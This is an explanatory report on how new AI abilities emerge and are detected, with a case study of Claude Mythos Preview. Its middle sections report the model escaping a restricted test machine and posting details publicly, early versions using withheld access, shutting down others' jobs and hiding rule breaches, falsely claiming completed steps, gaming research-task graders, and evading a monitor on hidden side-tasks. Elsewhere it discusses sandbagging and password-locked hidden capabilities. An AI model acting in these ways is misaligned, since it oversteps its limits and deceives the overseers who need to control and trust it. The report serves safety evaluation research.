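3. Howe then replaced the artificial language with a new one, and nine of ten forecasts were right, as one would expect from intervals designed to be right 90% of the time.

A good alarm must also stay silent when no ability is coming. To test this, Howe blocked the ability in 15 runs, and the alarm never went off. Ten of the networks trained on text without repetition, so they had nothing to copy, and the other five had only one layer, too few to form the circuit.

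Howe then designed a "trap" language to defeat the alarm, in which knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one even when nothing repeats. Networks trained on it therefore form previous-token heads whether or not they will ever learn to copy. The simple alarm failed in all ten blocked runs. Howe had predicted this failure, and repaired the alarm by requiring both the internal circuit and a slight early improvement in copying. The combined alarm gave no false warnings in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where the ability did appear, it ranked them perfectly, with a median warning of 1,900 steps.

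The fixed delay of 975 steps did not hold either. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, the gap between the alarm and the ability more than doubled. A ratio worked better than a fixed delay. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the time it took the ability to appear, and a forecast based on this ratio was right in all five runs of a further blind test. Nobody has shown that the ratio holds in a large training run, but if it did, the alarm for an ability that appeared on day 60 would come on about day 51.

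Howe states that the method needs a named ability with a known precursor, and that the evidence comes from one ability in small models. In published checkpoints from three families of larger models (up to about a billion parameters), the precursor also came first, but there were too few comparable runs to test individual forecasts. Most dangerous abilities have no known precursor, and a company that trains one very large model has no blocked runs to compare it with. Howe also recorded the predictions in a public code repository rather than an independent registry. Still, the failures are as useful as the successes, because they show how an alarm with an excellent record can fail completely once the training data change.

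### What holders of this view infer for oversight

*Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a 2024 letter by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, draws the most optimistic conclusion. Ng compares strict tests to a combination lock that opens only when every digit is right. Because the underlying skill grows gradually, he expects there to be "plenty of time to spot issues" as long as developers keep testing and monitoring their systems. They may well have time if they track success on each step of a task, but if they track only completed tasks, the first clear signal may come when the model is already dangerous. Gradual progress also doesn't guarantee much time when each new model uses far more computation than the last.

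A more demanding conclusion is that oversight bodies should require forecasts, score them and investigate the misses. Before a large training run, the company would name the abilities that concern it and record a predicted range for each, and the probability that the model will reach a dangerous level. The measurements would follow Schaeffer and colleagues' advice to use continuous scores where possible and large tests where only a strict score makes sense. Schaeffer and colleagues also want models and outputs to be open to independent study. A reviewer who receives only a table of final accuracies cannot rescore the answers to check an apparent jump or the absence of one.

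Scoring forecasts discourages vague ones. Under the Brier score, a company that gave a 5% chance to an ability that then appeared would receive a penalty of 0.90, and one that gave it 60% would receive 0.16. The reviewer should also compare each forecast with the assumption that nothing will change. Wide ranges should be penalised, because a company that predicts a score between 0 and 100 will never be wrong. False alarms also matter, because staff will learn to ignore warnings if most of them prove wrong.

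When a forecast misses a jump, the company needs to find out why. It can start by checking whether a finer score also jumped. If that score rose smoothly, the forecast relied on the wrong measure. If it jumped too, the ability may really appear abruptly, and the company needs a larger safety margin for similar abilities. A change in training data or method may also have broken the forecasting rule, which is why Howe recommends retesting an alarm after any change that could affect the timing. The company can repeat small runs with different random seeds to check whether luck is a plausible explanation.

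A company could forecast its models' mathematics scores accurately for years and still have no forecast for a skill that was not on its list.

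## The view that testing missed abilities the model already had

An ability can also look new because earlier tests failed to bring it out. On this view, the model could already do the task, perhaps months before someone found a better prompt or gave it the right tools. The classic example is step-by-step prompting, which made existing models much better at mathematics. If this explanation is right, safety margins and forecasts can both fail because they are based on measurements that were too low.

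### How evaluators bring out an ability

Evaluators use the term elicitation for trying to get the best performance a model can give. Suppose they want to know whether a model can fix a bug in an unfamiliar program. A bare request may fail because the model misunderstands what kind of answer to give, so they reword it and add a few solved examples. They then ask the model to reason step by step, which lets it write down intermediate results and use them later. With tools, it can run the program and read the error message, and a scaffold can split the job into smaller parts.

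More computation can help too. Evaluators can let the model reason for longer on each attempt, or collect 100 attempts and keep whichever repair passes the program's own tests. They can also fine-tune the model on a few repaired programs, but only lightly, because a long training run could teach it a new skill.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt cannot supply the ability itself. For example, a prompt can ask a model to translate French words as a professional would, but it cannot include a French–English dictionary. The hints that van Adrichem and colleagues gave to small models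 would not count as reasonable prompts, because some contained part of the solution. The definition also leaves out abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, which matter whenever users can fine-tune the model.

### Gains without retraining

By 2023, researchers had found many cheap ways to improve a model after training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) called these post-training enhancements. The published gains came from different tests, so Davidson and colleagues converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computation *C* scores as well with the enhancement as a model trained with computation *C*′ does without it, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

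For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimated that the enhancement improved performance as much as increasing training computation more than 20-fold would have. They sorted such enhancements into five types, and the table gives one example of each.

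| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolds | An agent that searches for solutions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
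| Choosing a solution | A second model picks the best of 100 attempts | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better training data | Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. A fine-tuning run at 0.1% of that would cost $50,000, and many people who could never afford to train such a model could afford that.

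The individual figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and the models they compared sometimes differed in other ways. Many gains were narrow. Training a model to follow instructions improved its results on tests of that skill as much as using more than 3,900 times the computation would have, but it brought no gain on many other language tests. Enhancements often worked only in sufficiently large models, so a new prompt that does little for one model may greatly improve its successor. In that case it is hard to say whether earlier tests missed the ability or the larger model gained it.

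### Password-locked models

Evaluators rarely know which abilities their tests have missed, which makes it hard to judge the tests. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore hid abilities deliberately, by fine-tuning a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. In the programming experiment, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to imitate the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password, and compared the result to the model's score with it.

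Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that called for a long answer, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked performance on others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

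Poor examples worked less well. Locked models given answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, did better than Llama 7B but never reached their own hidden level, however many examples they saw. On one task, explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, even good examples left the models well short of that level. When evaluators had only poor examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the hidden performance, unless the examples were too poor.

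This is encouraging for skills that evaluators can demonstrate, but less so for a model that surpasses its testers, because they can't write the examples. The locks were also artificial. Fine-tuning had created them, so it may have been unusually good at removing them, though the researchers found broadly similar results on a toy task with models that were locked from scratch. Fine-tuning also can't show how much a model would gain from tools or a scaffold.

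### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Scores depend on how few moves it needs compared with people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

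ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the test, explains the difference. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup uses memory features built by the model's developer. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, ARC Prize published scores at every level of reasoning effort:

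| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapted setup, the model did better at the lowest effort level than it did at the highest with the standard setup. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The model therefore needed a better memory rather than more computation.

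The dispute over setups dates from July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to a setup that discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the record grew too long. On the public games, enabling two memory settings raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI, which has an interest in the higher score, argues that tests should use the same settings as its products. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach keeps comparisons fair.

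The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models, and the adapted one for finding out what a particular model can do. Oversight bodies mostly need to know what a model can do, since people who misuse it will not restrict themselves to a minimal interface. A single score means little unless readers know which setup produced it.

Mixing test setups can also exaggerate a jump. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score for each model, 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, featured the 99.9% score, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that adapted software had produced it. That headline overstates the software's role, because GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games with similar memory settings. The new model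 was much better, and the standard setup did not measure all it could do.

A badly chosen test setting can create an apparent gain in ability. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the unedited model already scored 44–52% with its long reasoning mode off, as it is by default. The 7.9% score came from testing with the mode on, when the model usually repeated itself until it ran out of space.

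### What a failed search shows

If a model has probability *p* of succeeding at a dangerous task on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1%, an evaluator who tries ten times has about a 10% chance of seeing the model succeed, and one who tries 100 times has a 63% chance. Even 100 failures can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate just under 3%. A rate that low may still be enough for someone who can run the model thousands of times and recognise a success.

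The calculation also applies to only one setup, and a different prompt or tool may change *p* completely. So when evaluators report no evidence of an ability, a reviewer needs to know how thoroughly they tested for it. A model may also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Mowshowitz (2026) raises this worry about GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

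For the same reasons, a model can cross a capability threshold, the level at which stronger safeguards or review are due, after its assessment and with no change to its weights. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored well below 30% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official setup, but above 30% with two settings changed. If a company had promised to review any model that scored 30%, the second result would require it to consider reclassification, which means moving the model to a different risk tier.

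Outsiders can make such improvements too. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system built on an openly published model. The system scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours. The agent kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code to consult later. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices, including some further training, so evaluators who tried one obvious improvement at a time might have badly underestimated the model.

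### How much effort is enough

One objection is that testers can always try another prompt or scaffold to elicit an ability, so a company that had to try every one could never finish an assessment.

The usual reply is that evaluators can match their effort to what a real user could put in. For a hobbyist with a subscription, that might mean a few days with the best commercially available tools. A well-funded criminal group could hire specialist engineers for months, so a test modeled on that group needs a much larger budget.

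Evaluators might also stop testing when extra effort no longer helps. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as models think for longer. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra gained 16 points between medium and high effort, then 4.5 and 3.4 points at the next two levels. The adapted setup brought it close to 100%, so its scores on the standard setup had leveled off well below what it could do. Evaluators who see a plateau therefore have reason to try a different setup before they stop.

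Matching a real user's budget can still be expensive for evaluators, because they have to test many tasks while a user may need only one. Davidson and colleagues observe that running costs matter little to someone who wants to demonstrate an ability once. If an ordinary answer costs ten cents, a method 200 times as expensive costs $20.

### Elicitation standards and retesting

Those who favour this explanation conclude that oversight bodies should set a minimum standard for elicitation. The standard could specify which tools and scaffolds evaluators must try, how many attempts to allow, how much reasoning effort to use and when to fine-tune. Companies would publish the setup beside each score. When an ability seems new, they would also run the previous model with the same setup. If the older model succeeds too, the earlier tests missed the ability.

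Before relying on a team's finding that a model lacks an ability, an oversight body could give the team a password-locked model with a known hidden skill and see whether they recover it. If they fail, their claim to have searched thoroughly is weak, but success with an artificial lock doesn't guarantee success with a real model.

No standard can cover tools that do not exist yet, so Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety margin, which they call a "safety buffer". Companies would also retest models already in use when better tools or scaffolds appear. Repeating every test after each software update would be impractical, but a company could rerun a few of the hardest tasks and return to the full set if those scores rise. Once a model's weights are public, the company can no longer restrict the copies, so the results of a retest can only be used to warn people.

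## Claude Mythos Preview as a test of the three views

Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of the three explanations because Anthropic described its development in unusual detail, outside groups tested it repeatedly, and later Claude models offer a partial comparison. None of the explanations fits all the evidence, and how well each one fits depends largely on the skill being examined. Earlier models could already find flaws in software but could rarely turn them into working attacks.

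### From training to internal use

During training, Anthropic saw early signs that Claude Mythos Preview would have very strong general abilities, and worried that it might damage internal systems if it behaved badly. For the first time, the company arranged a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

Over the following weeks, testers found that the model could discover unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks that exploited them. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and, at its own discretion, limited it to selected partners. The company has a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had recently reached its third version. However, Anthropic states in the system card that its decision to withhold the model did not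 stem from that policy.

### What the 24-hour review tested

With earlier models, staff could start using a new version as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. That included using it in coding agents, which take long series of actions with little supervision. This time Anthropic kept the model out of such tools for 24 hours and gave access only to a small group. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. Among other things, they:

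- ran large numbers of automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, some of them while suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test
- checked whether it was underperforming on purpose
- gave it a week's worth of real requests that staff had made to coding agents
- pressed it to steal its own weights or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys.

The team found no sign that the model was pursuing harmful goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. The model had refused to attempt the thefts, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at completing hidden side-tasks without a monitor noticing. It also sometimes claimed to have carried out steps that it had not, or submitted proofs it knew were incorrect.

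### Behaviour that appeared only in use

The most concerning behaviour emerged later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a tester instructed the model to try to escape a restricted test computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model had also posted details of what it had done on obscure public websites.

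In other incidents, early versions published internal technical material against a user's wishes, shut down colleagues' evaluation jobs along with the one they were supposed to stop, and used access that staff had deliberately withheld. In rare cases they then tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic changed the training several times in response. It saw no cases as severe in the final version, but warned partners not to use the model where a reckless action would be hard to reverse.

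The review missed this partly because the behaviour was rare. Early versions tried to hide a breach of the rules in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Even at exactly that rate, a team that examined 10,000 interactions would have only about a 10% chance of seeing a case, and would need roughly 300,000 for a 95% chance. The worst behaviour also tended to occur in long working sessions, which are hard to imitate in automated tests. Restricting access to a small group reduced the danger during the review, but it also reduced the variety of tasks. Anthropic adds that the short deadline encouraged the team to focus on blatant failures, and that a rehearsal on an earlier version would have helped.

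There had been some warning. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around limits on its internet access so that it could take a shortcut. Staff knew about loosely similar behaviour when they approved internal use, but could not tell how it would carry over to real work.

These incidents reveal more about the model's propensity to misbehave than about its capability. On tests that isolated the model's tendencies, even the early versions looked safer than Opus 4.6. The risk rose because the model could do more when it misbehaved, and because staff trusted it with more freedom. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) therefore calls Mythos Preview the company's best-aligned model so far, while rating the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company also acknowledges errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes.

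### Results on security tests

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is working code that takes advantage of one. Shortly before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Mythos Preview was much better at both, but it improved more at exploiting them.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
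| Working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Full control of open-source programs, from about 7,000 entry points | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench: full control, out of 41 flaws in a browser component | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: working exploits, out of 898 flaws | 15 | 157 |
| AISI's simulated network attack: average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

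*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's Cybersecurity Capabilities* reports the Firefox and open-source results. In the Firefox test, the model received crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and had to turn one into an exploit, with some of the browser's usual defences absent. The open-source test used a five-level scale, from a simple crash to full control of the program. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs.

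The other two exploit tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, did not exist when Anthropic announced the model. Cheng and colleagues explain that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough at the time, and that academic researchers produced these two over the following weeks.

AISI independently tested an early version of Mythos Preview. The model solved 73% of expert-level security puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested it on two simulated attacks on whole networks. The first has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It failed on the second, which targets a simulated industrial control system.

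In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint, which completed the first attack in six of ten attempts and the second in three. AISI says that later versions of the same model can change its estimates of what leading systems can do. A reader of the first evaluation would have concluded that industrial systems were still beyond the model, but testing a later version showed otherwise.

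Neither simulation had defenders who responded to the attack. AISI has since added a third network with some basic protection, such as antivirus software. In results that Anthropic published in July, no model had completed the attack on this network, though Mythos Preview had reached step 21 of 23. Mythos Preview was also still the only model to have completed the industrial attack, even though its successor, Claude Mythos 5, was stronger on most other tests. Each model had only ten attempts, so some of these differences may be luck.

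### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's partner programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders time to repair important software before similar models became common. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the members, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered them $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. Partners could use the model only for security work. Anthropic monitored them for misuse but did not block their requests automatically, because defenders often need to do the same things as attackers.

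When Anthropic announced the model, software maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found. To avoid overwhelming maintainers, Anthropic had professional reviewers check the most serious reports before passing them on. The reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the 198 reports they had examined.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier accepts that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but objects that a private company was deciding alone which infrastructure to defend first. He also sees no reason to think the model is unique, and points out that OpenAI soon withheld a security model of its own.

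Anthropic restricted general use of models of this class for nine weeks. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes high-risk requests, including some about security and biology, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The public therefore gained access to most of the model's general ability, while Anthropic continued to restrict the security skills that had worried it in April.

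### Whether Anthropic trained the skill

Anthropic states in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s Cybersecurity Capabilities* that it "did not explicitly train" the model to have these skills. General improvement could plausibly have produced them, since repairing a flaw in a program requires much of the knowledge needed to exploit it.

Anthropic's wording is narrower than some accounts of it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company did not train the model on security-related tasks. Anthropic's statement could still be true if the training had included some security exercises within a broad range of coding practice.

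The main rival explanation is that Anthropic did use reinforcement learning on such tasks. They suit the method because a computer can check whether an attack worked and there is plenty of public software to practise on. Anthropic already had suitable test environments from its safety evaluations. Mythos Preview improved most in security, substantially in software engineering and less in most other areas. Targeted practice often produces that pattern, whereas more pretraining tends to bring modest gains in all areas. But this is an inference from published scores, not from knowledge of the training data.

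Better evidence arrived in July. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company states that it "intentionally avoided training" both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on security tasks. Anthropic compared them with Mythos 5, whose security skills are modestly better than those of Mythos Preview:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
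| Share of about 830 open-source entry points with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Full control of an open-source program | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench, over all trials | 2 | 99 | 132 |

If the company's description of the training is right, general improvement alone raised the number of Firefox exploits sixfold from one Opus model to the next. That makes the company's account of Mythos Preview much more credible than it was in April, but does not prove it, because the same ability can have different causes in different models.

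The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is harder to explain by general improvement. The two models are about equally good at finding flaws and perform similarly on many tests outside security, yet Mythos 5 is clearly better at exploits. Security training would explain this, but so might a larger model or different coding tasks. The comparison is also imperfect because Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on text generated by other models. If those included a Mythos model, Opus 5 could have picked up some of its skill.

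ITPro reported that Anthropic also experimented with reducing security abilities in particular while training Opus 4.7, which was released shortly after Mythos Preview. This suggests Anthropic thought it might be able to limit those abilities without making the model worse at everything else.

An outside reviewer could settle much of the dispute with a list of the reinforcement-learning tasks used for Mythos Preview and the share that involved attacking software. Even for the model's successor, Anthropic describes the training only in broad categories, such as public web data and text generated by other models. The company attributes Mythos Preview's unusually large overall gains to particular advances by its human researchers. It has given outside reviewers some further details about these advances but considers those details too sensitive to publish.

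Whether the skill counts as an emergent capability depends partly on whether Anthropic trained the model to write exploits. If it did, it should have expected some improvement, and only the amount could have been a surprise.

### How well a sudden jump fits

The exploit results look like an ability that appeared abruptly. Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded at a task that Mythos Preview performed routinely. The jump also appears on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress by checking 16 capabilities separately. Cheng and colleagues found that every model could trigger the flaws and that models from Opus 4.6 onward made some progress inside the browser component's first line of defence. Only Mythos Preview reliably got past it, doing so for more than half of the flaws.

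Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measures the jump with a single index that combines about fifteen security benchmarks, mostly about exploits. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

If the earlier trend had continued, a model this good at exploits would have arrived around November 2026, seven months later than it did. That is a large departure from the trend, but a company that relied on the trend would still have expected the ability and been wrong about the date. The error would have mattered a great deal, because seven months is longer than the period from the start of internal use to the public release of Fable 5.

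Comparing two finished models also cannot show that the ability appeared suddenly in training. Anthropic has not disclosed how much more computation it used for Mythos Preview than for Opus 4.6, so the ability may have grown steadily with computation. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 and that the April version was much stronger, which suggests that some of the progress was gradual. Plotting the exploit scores of all the saved checkpoints against training computation or loss would show whether the ability rose steadily or appeared in one short stretch. Anthropic could produce such a plot without releasing any exploit.

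### How well measurement explains it

Scoring accounts for part of the contrast in the Firefox test. Anthropic found that nearly all the successful attempts used the same two flaws, even when the model had started from a different crash. Once a model can exploit those two, it can succeed in almost every trial, so a small gain in skill may add a hundred successes to the total. Opus 4.6 could exploit one distinct flaw, unreliably, while Mythos Preview could exploit four. Without the two most commonly used flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models.

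The open-source test shows a similar contrast between strict and lenient scores. Cases of full control rose from zero to ten, but crashes at the two lowest severity levels only slightly more than doubled.

AISI's first simulated attack is another example of many small gains adding up. If its 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completed each with probability 0.87 would finish the whole attack about once in 100 attempts. Three successes in ten would need a per-step probability of about 0.96, and six in ten about 0.98. The real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

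Mythos Preview solved every challenge it attempted in Cybench, an established set of security puzzles, so that test could not measure how far it had advanced beyond earlier models. Epoch AI gives this as one reason some observers thought GPT-5.5 was just as capable. The difference became clear only when harder tests appeared.

This explanation does less well on forecasting, because AISI underestimated the new models even though it had been tracking a finer measure for some time. The measure is how long a task can be, in hours of expert work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not measure exactly how far they exceeded them, because Mythos Preview solved all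 six of AISI's longest tasks every time, even with a tight limit on computation.

Anthropic's internal data might have allowed a better forecast. To find out, a reviewer would need the earlier models' results on each step of an exploit and any prediction staff recorded before training. Anthropic could have predicted the ability if smaller models had been improving steadily on every step, but partial scores would have given little warning if those models had stalled at the same defences until Mythos Preview got past them.

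### Whether earlier models already had the skill

Finding vulnerabilities is the skill that earlier tests are most likely to have underestimated. Epoch AI found that 21 major organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April, and 262% more in May. Project Glasswing greatly increased spending on the search for such flaws over the same period, so although the rise looks like the effect of a far better model, earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

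Some evidence suggests they could have. The security company AISLE reports that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview, though flaws are easier to recognise when one knows where to look. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already run several other AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one further flaw, a minor one, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was much better than the other tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages in this area may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. These advantages still save defenders a lot of time.

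For exploits, better elicitation explains much less. Anthropic searched for new flaws with the same simple scaffold it had used in earlier exercises, so a more elaborate scaffold does not explain how it discovered the skill. Opus 4.6 had several hundred attempts at the Firefox flaws. On ExploitBench, all the models ran with the same software and turn limit, and only Mythos Preview ever achieved full control.

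Elicitation may still have made some difference. One other model, using a company's private scaffold, achieved full control on two of the 41 ExploitBench flaws. AISI found that models were still making progress at its computation limit, so its results probably understate what both old and new models can do.

The missing experiment is a determined attempt to get exploits out of Opus 4.6, with a large budget, the best available scaffold and light fine-tuning on a few worked examples. Outsiders can try the budget and scaffold while Anthropic offers the model, but fine-tuning would need the company's cooperation. A large improvement from a few examples would suggest that Opus 4.6 already had most of the skill. It would also narrow the dispute over origins, because any security training Mythos Preview received might have brought out an existing ability more than it created a new one.

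## How new abilities are detected during training and internal use

Before release, developers can look for new abilities by testing checkpoints, watching for a break in the overall trend, using one model to search for another's abilities, reading transcripts, listening to staff and outside testers, or examining the network's internals. Most of these methods find only what someone thought to look for, and the more open-ended ones are slower or harder to interpret.

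### Repeated tests on checkpoints

Developers routinely run the same tests on each checkpoint and compare the scores with those of earlier checkpoints and models. This takes few resources and will usually catch a gain in a skill the tests cover, but it can't reveal other skills, and it stops working when scores get close to the maximum.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when nobody can reliably tell the leading models apart and their scores are near the best any model has achieved. To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. If the result is *R*, the saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and the best model gets 90% right. If the fifth-best gets 80%, the index is 0.02, but if it gets 88%, the index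 is 0.82. (To stop very large tests from dominating, the formula treats 10,000 questions as if they were only 100.)

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks in the study were saturated, and older ones were more likely to be. Benchmarks that experts assembled lasted longer. Keeping the questions private made little difference, but only four of the 60 were private, so the evidence on that point is thin.

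Models can also tie at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. This may be more dangerous for an oversight body than a tie at a high score, because a test that every model fails looks reassuring until a new training method lets some models score higher.

A test can stop being useful for safety while still separating models. Anthropic uses a set of AI research tasks with thresholds based on how long the work would take a skilled person. A score below the threshold is evidence that the model lacks the ability. On one task, speeding up the training of a language model, a fourfold speedup corresponds to four to eight hours of human work. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged a 17-fold speedup, Opus 4.6 34-fold and Mythos Preview 52-fold. The scores rank the models, but all are so far past the threshold that the test can no longer rule out the ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on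 its staff's daily experience with Mythos Preview. In a July commentary, *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz complained that the company was still "going on vibes" in this area.

Saturation can also make it unclear whether a high score is a real warning. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

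Developers also need to check high scores, because a model can get them by cheating. In the AI research tasks, Anthropic caught Mythos Preview cheating in two ways it had not seen in these tests before. In one, the model moved its work outside the part of the program that the test timed. In the other, it trained a forecasting system on the data that the grader would use. Anthropic excluded the flawed runs, but a developer who looked only at scores would have recorded a large improvement in research skill. The transcripts showed instead that the model was good at finding loopholes, which no one had set out to measure.

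### A break in the trend of a combined index

When models score near the maximum on individual tests, a developer can combine results from many tests and look for a change in the overall rate of progress. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic began using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI developed. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts people and exam questions on one scale. It treats models as the people and whole benchmarks as the questions.

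Each model gets a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. In the usual form of the theory, the model's expected score is 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), where *a* sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points above should score 88%.

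A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Models don't all need scores on the same tests, because a model with scores on two tests links the other models that have a score on either one. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its index values are not comparable with Epoch AI's, because few models have scores on both Anthropic's internal tests and the public ones.

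Anthropic plots the index against time for its models that set a new high. It picks a breakpoint, fits one straight line before it and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio. If the index rose by 10 points a year before the breakpoint and 20 points a year after, the ratio is 2.0.

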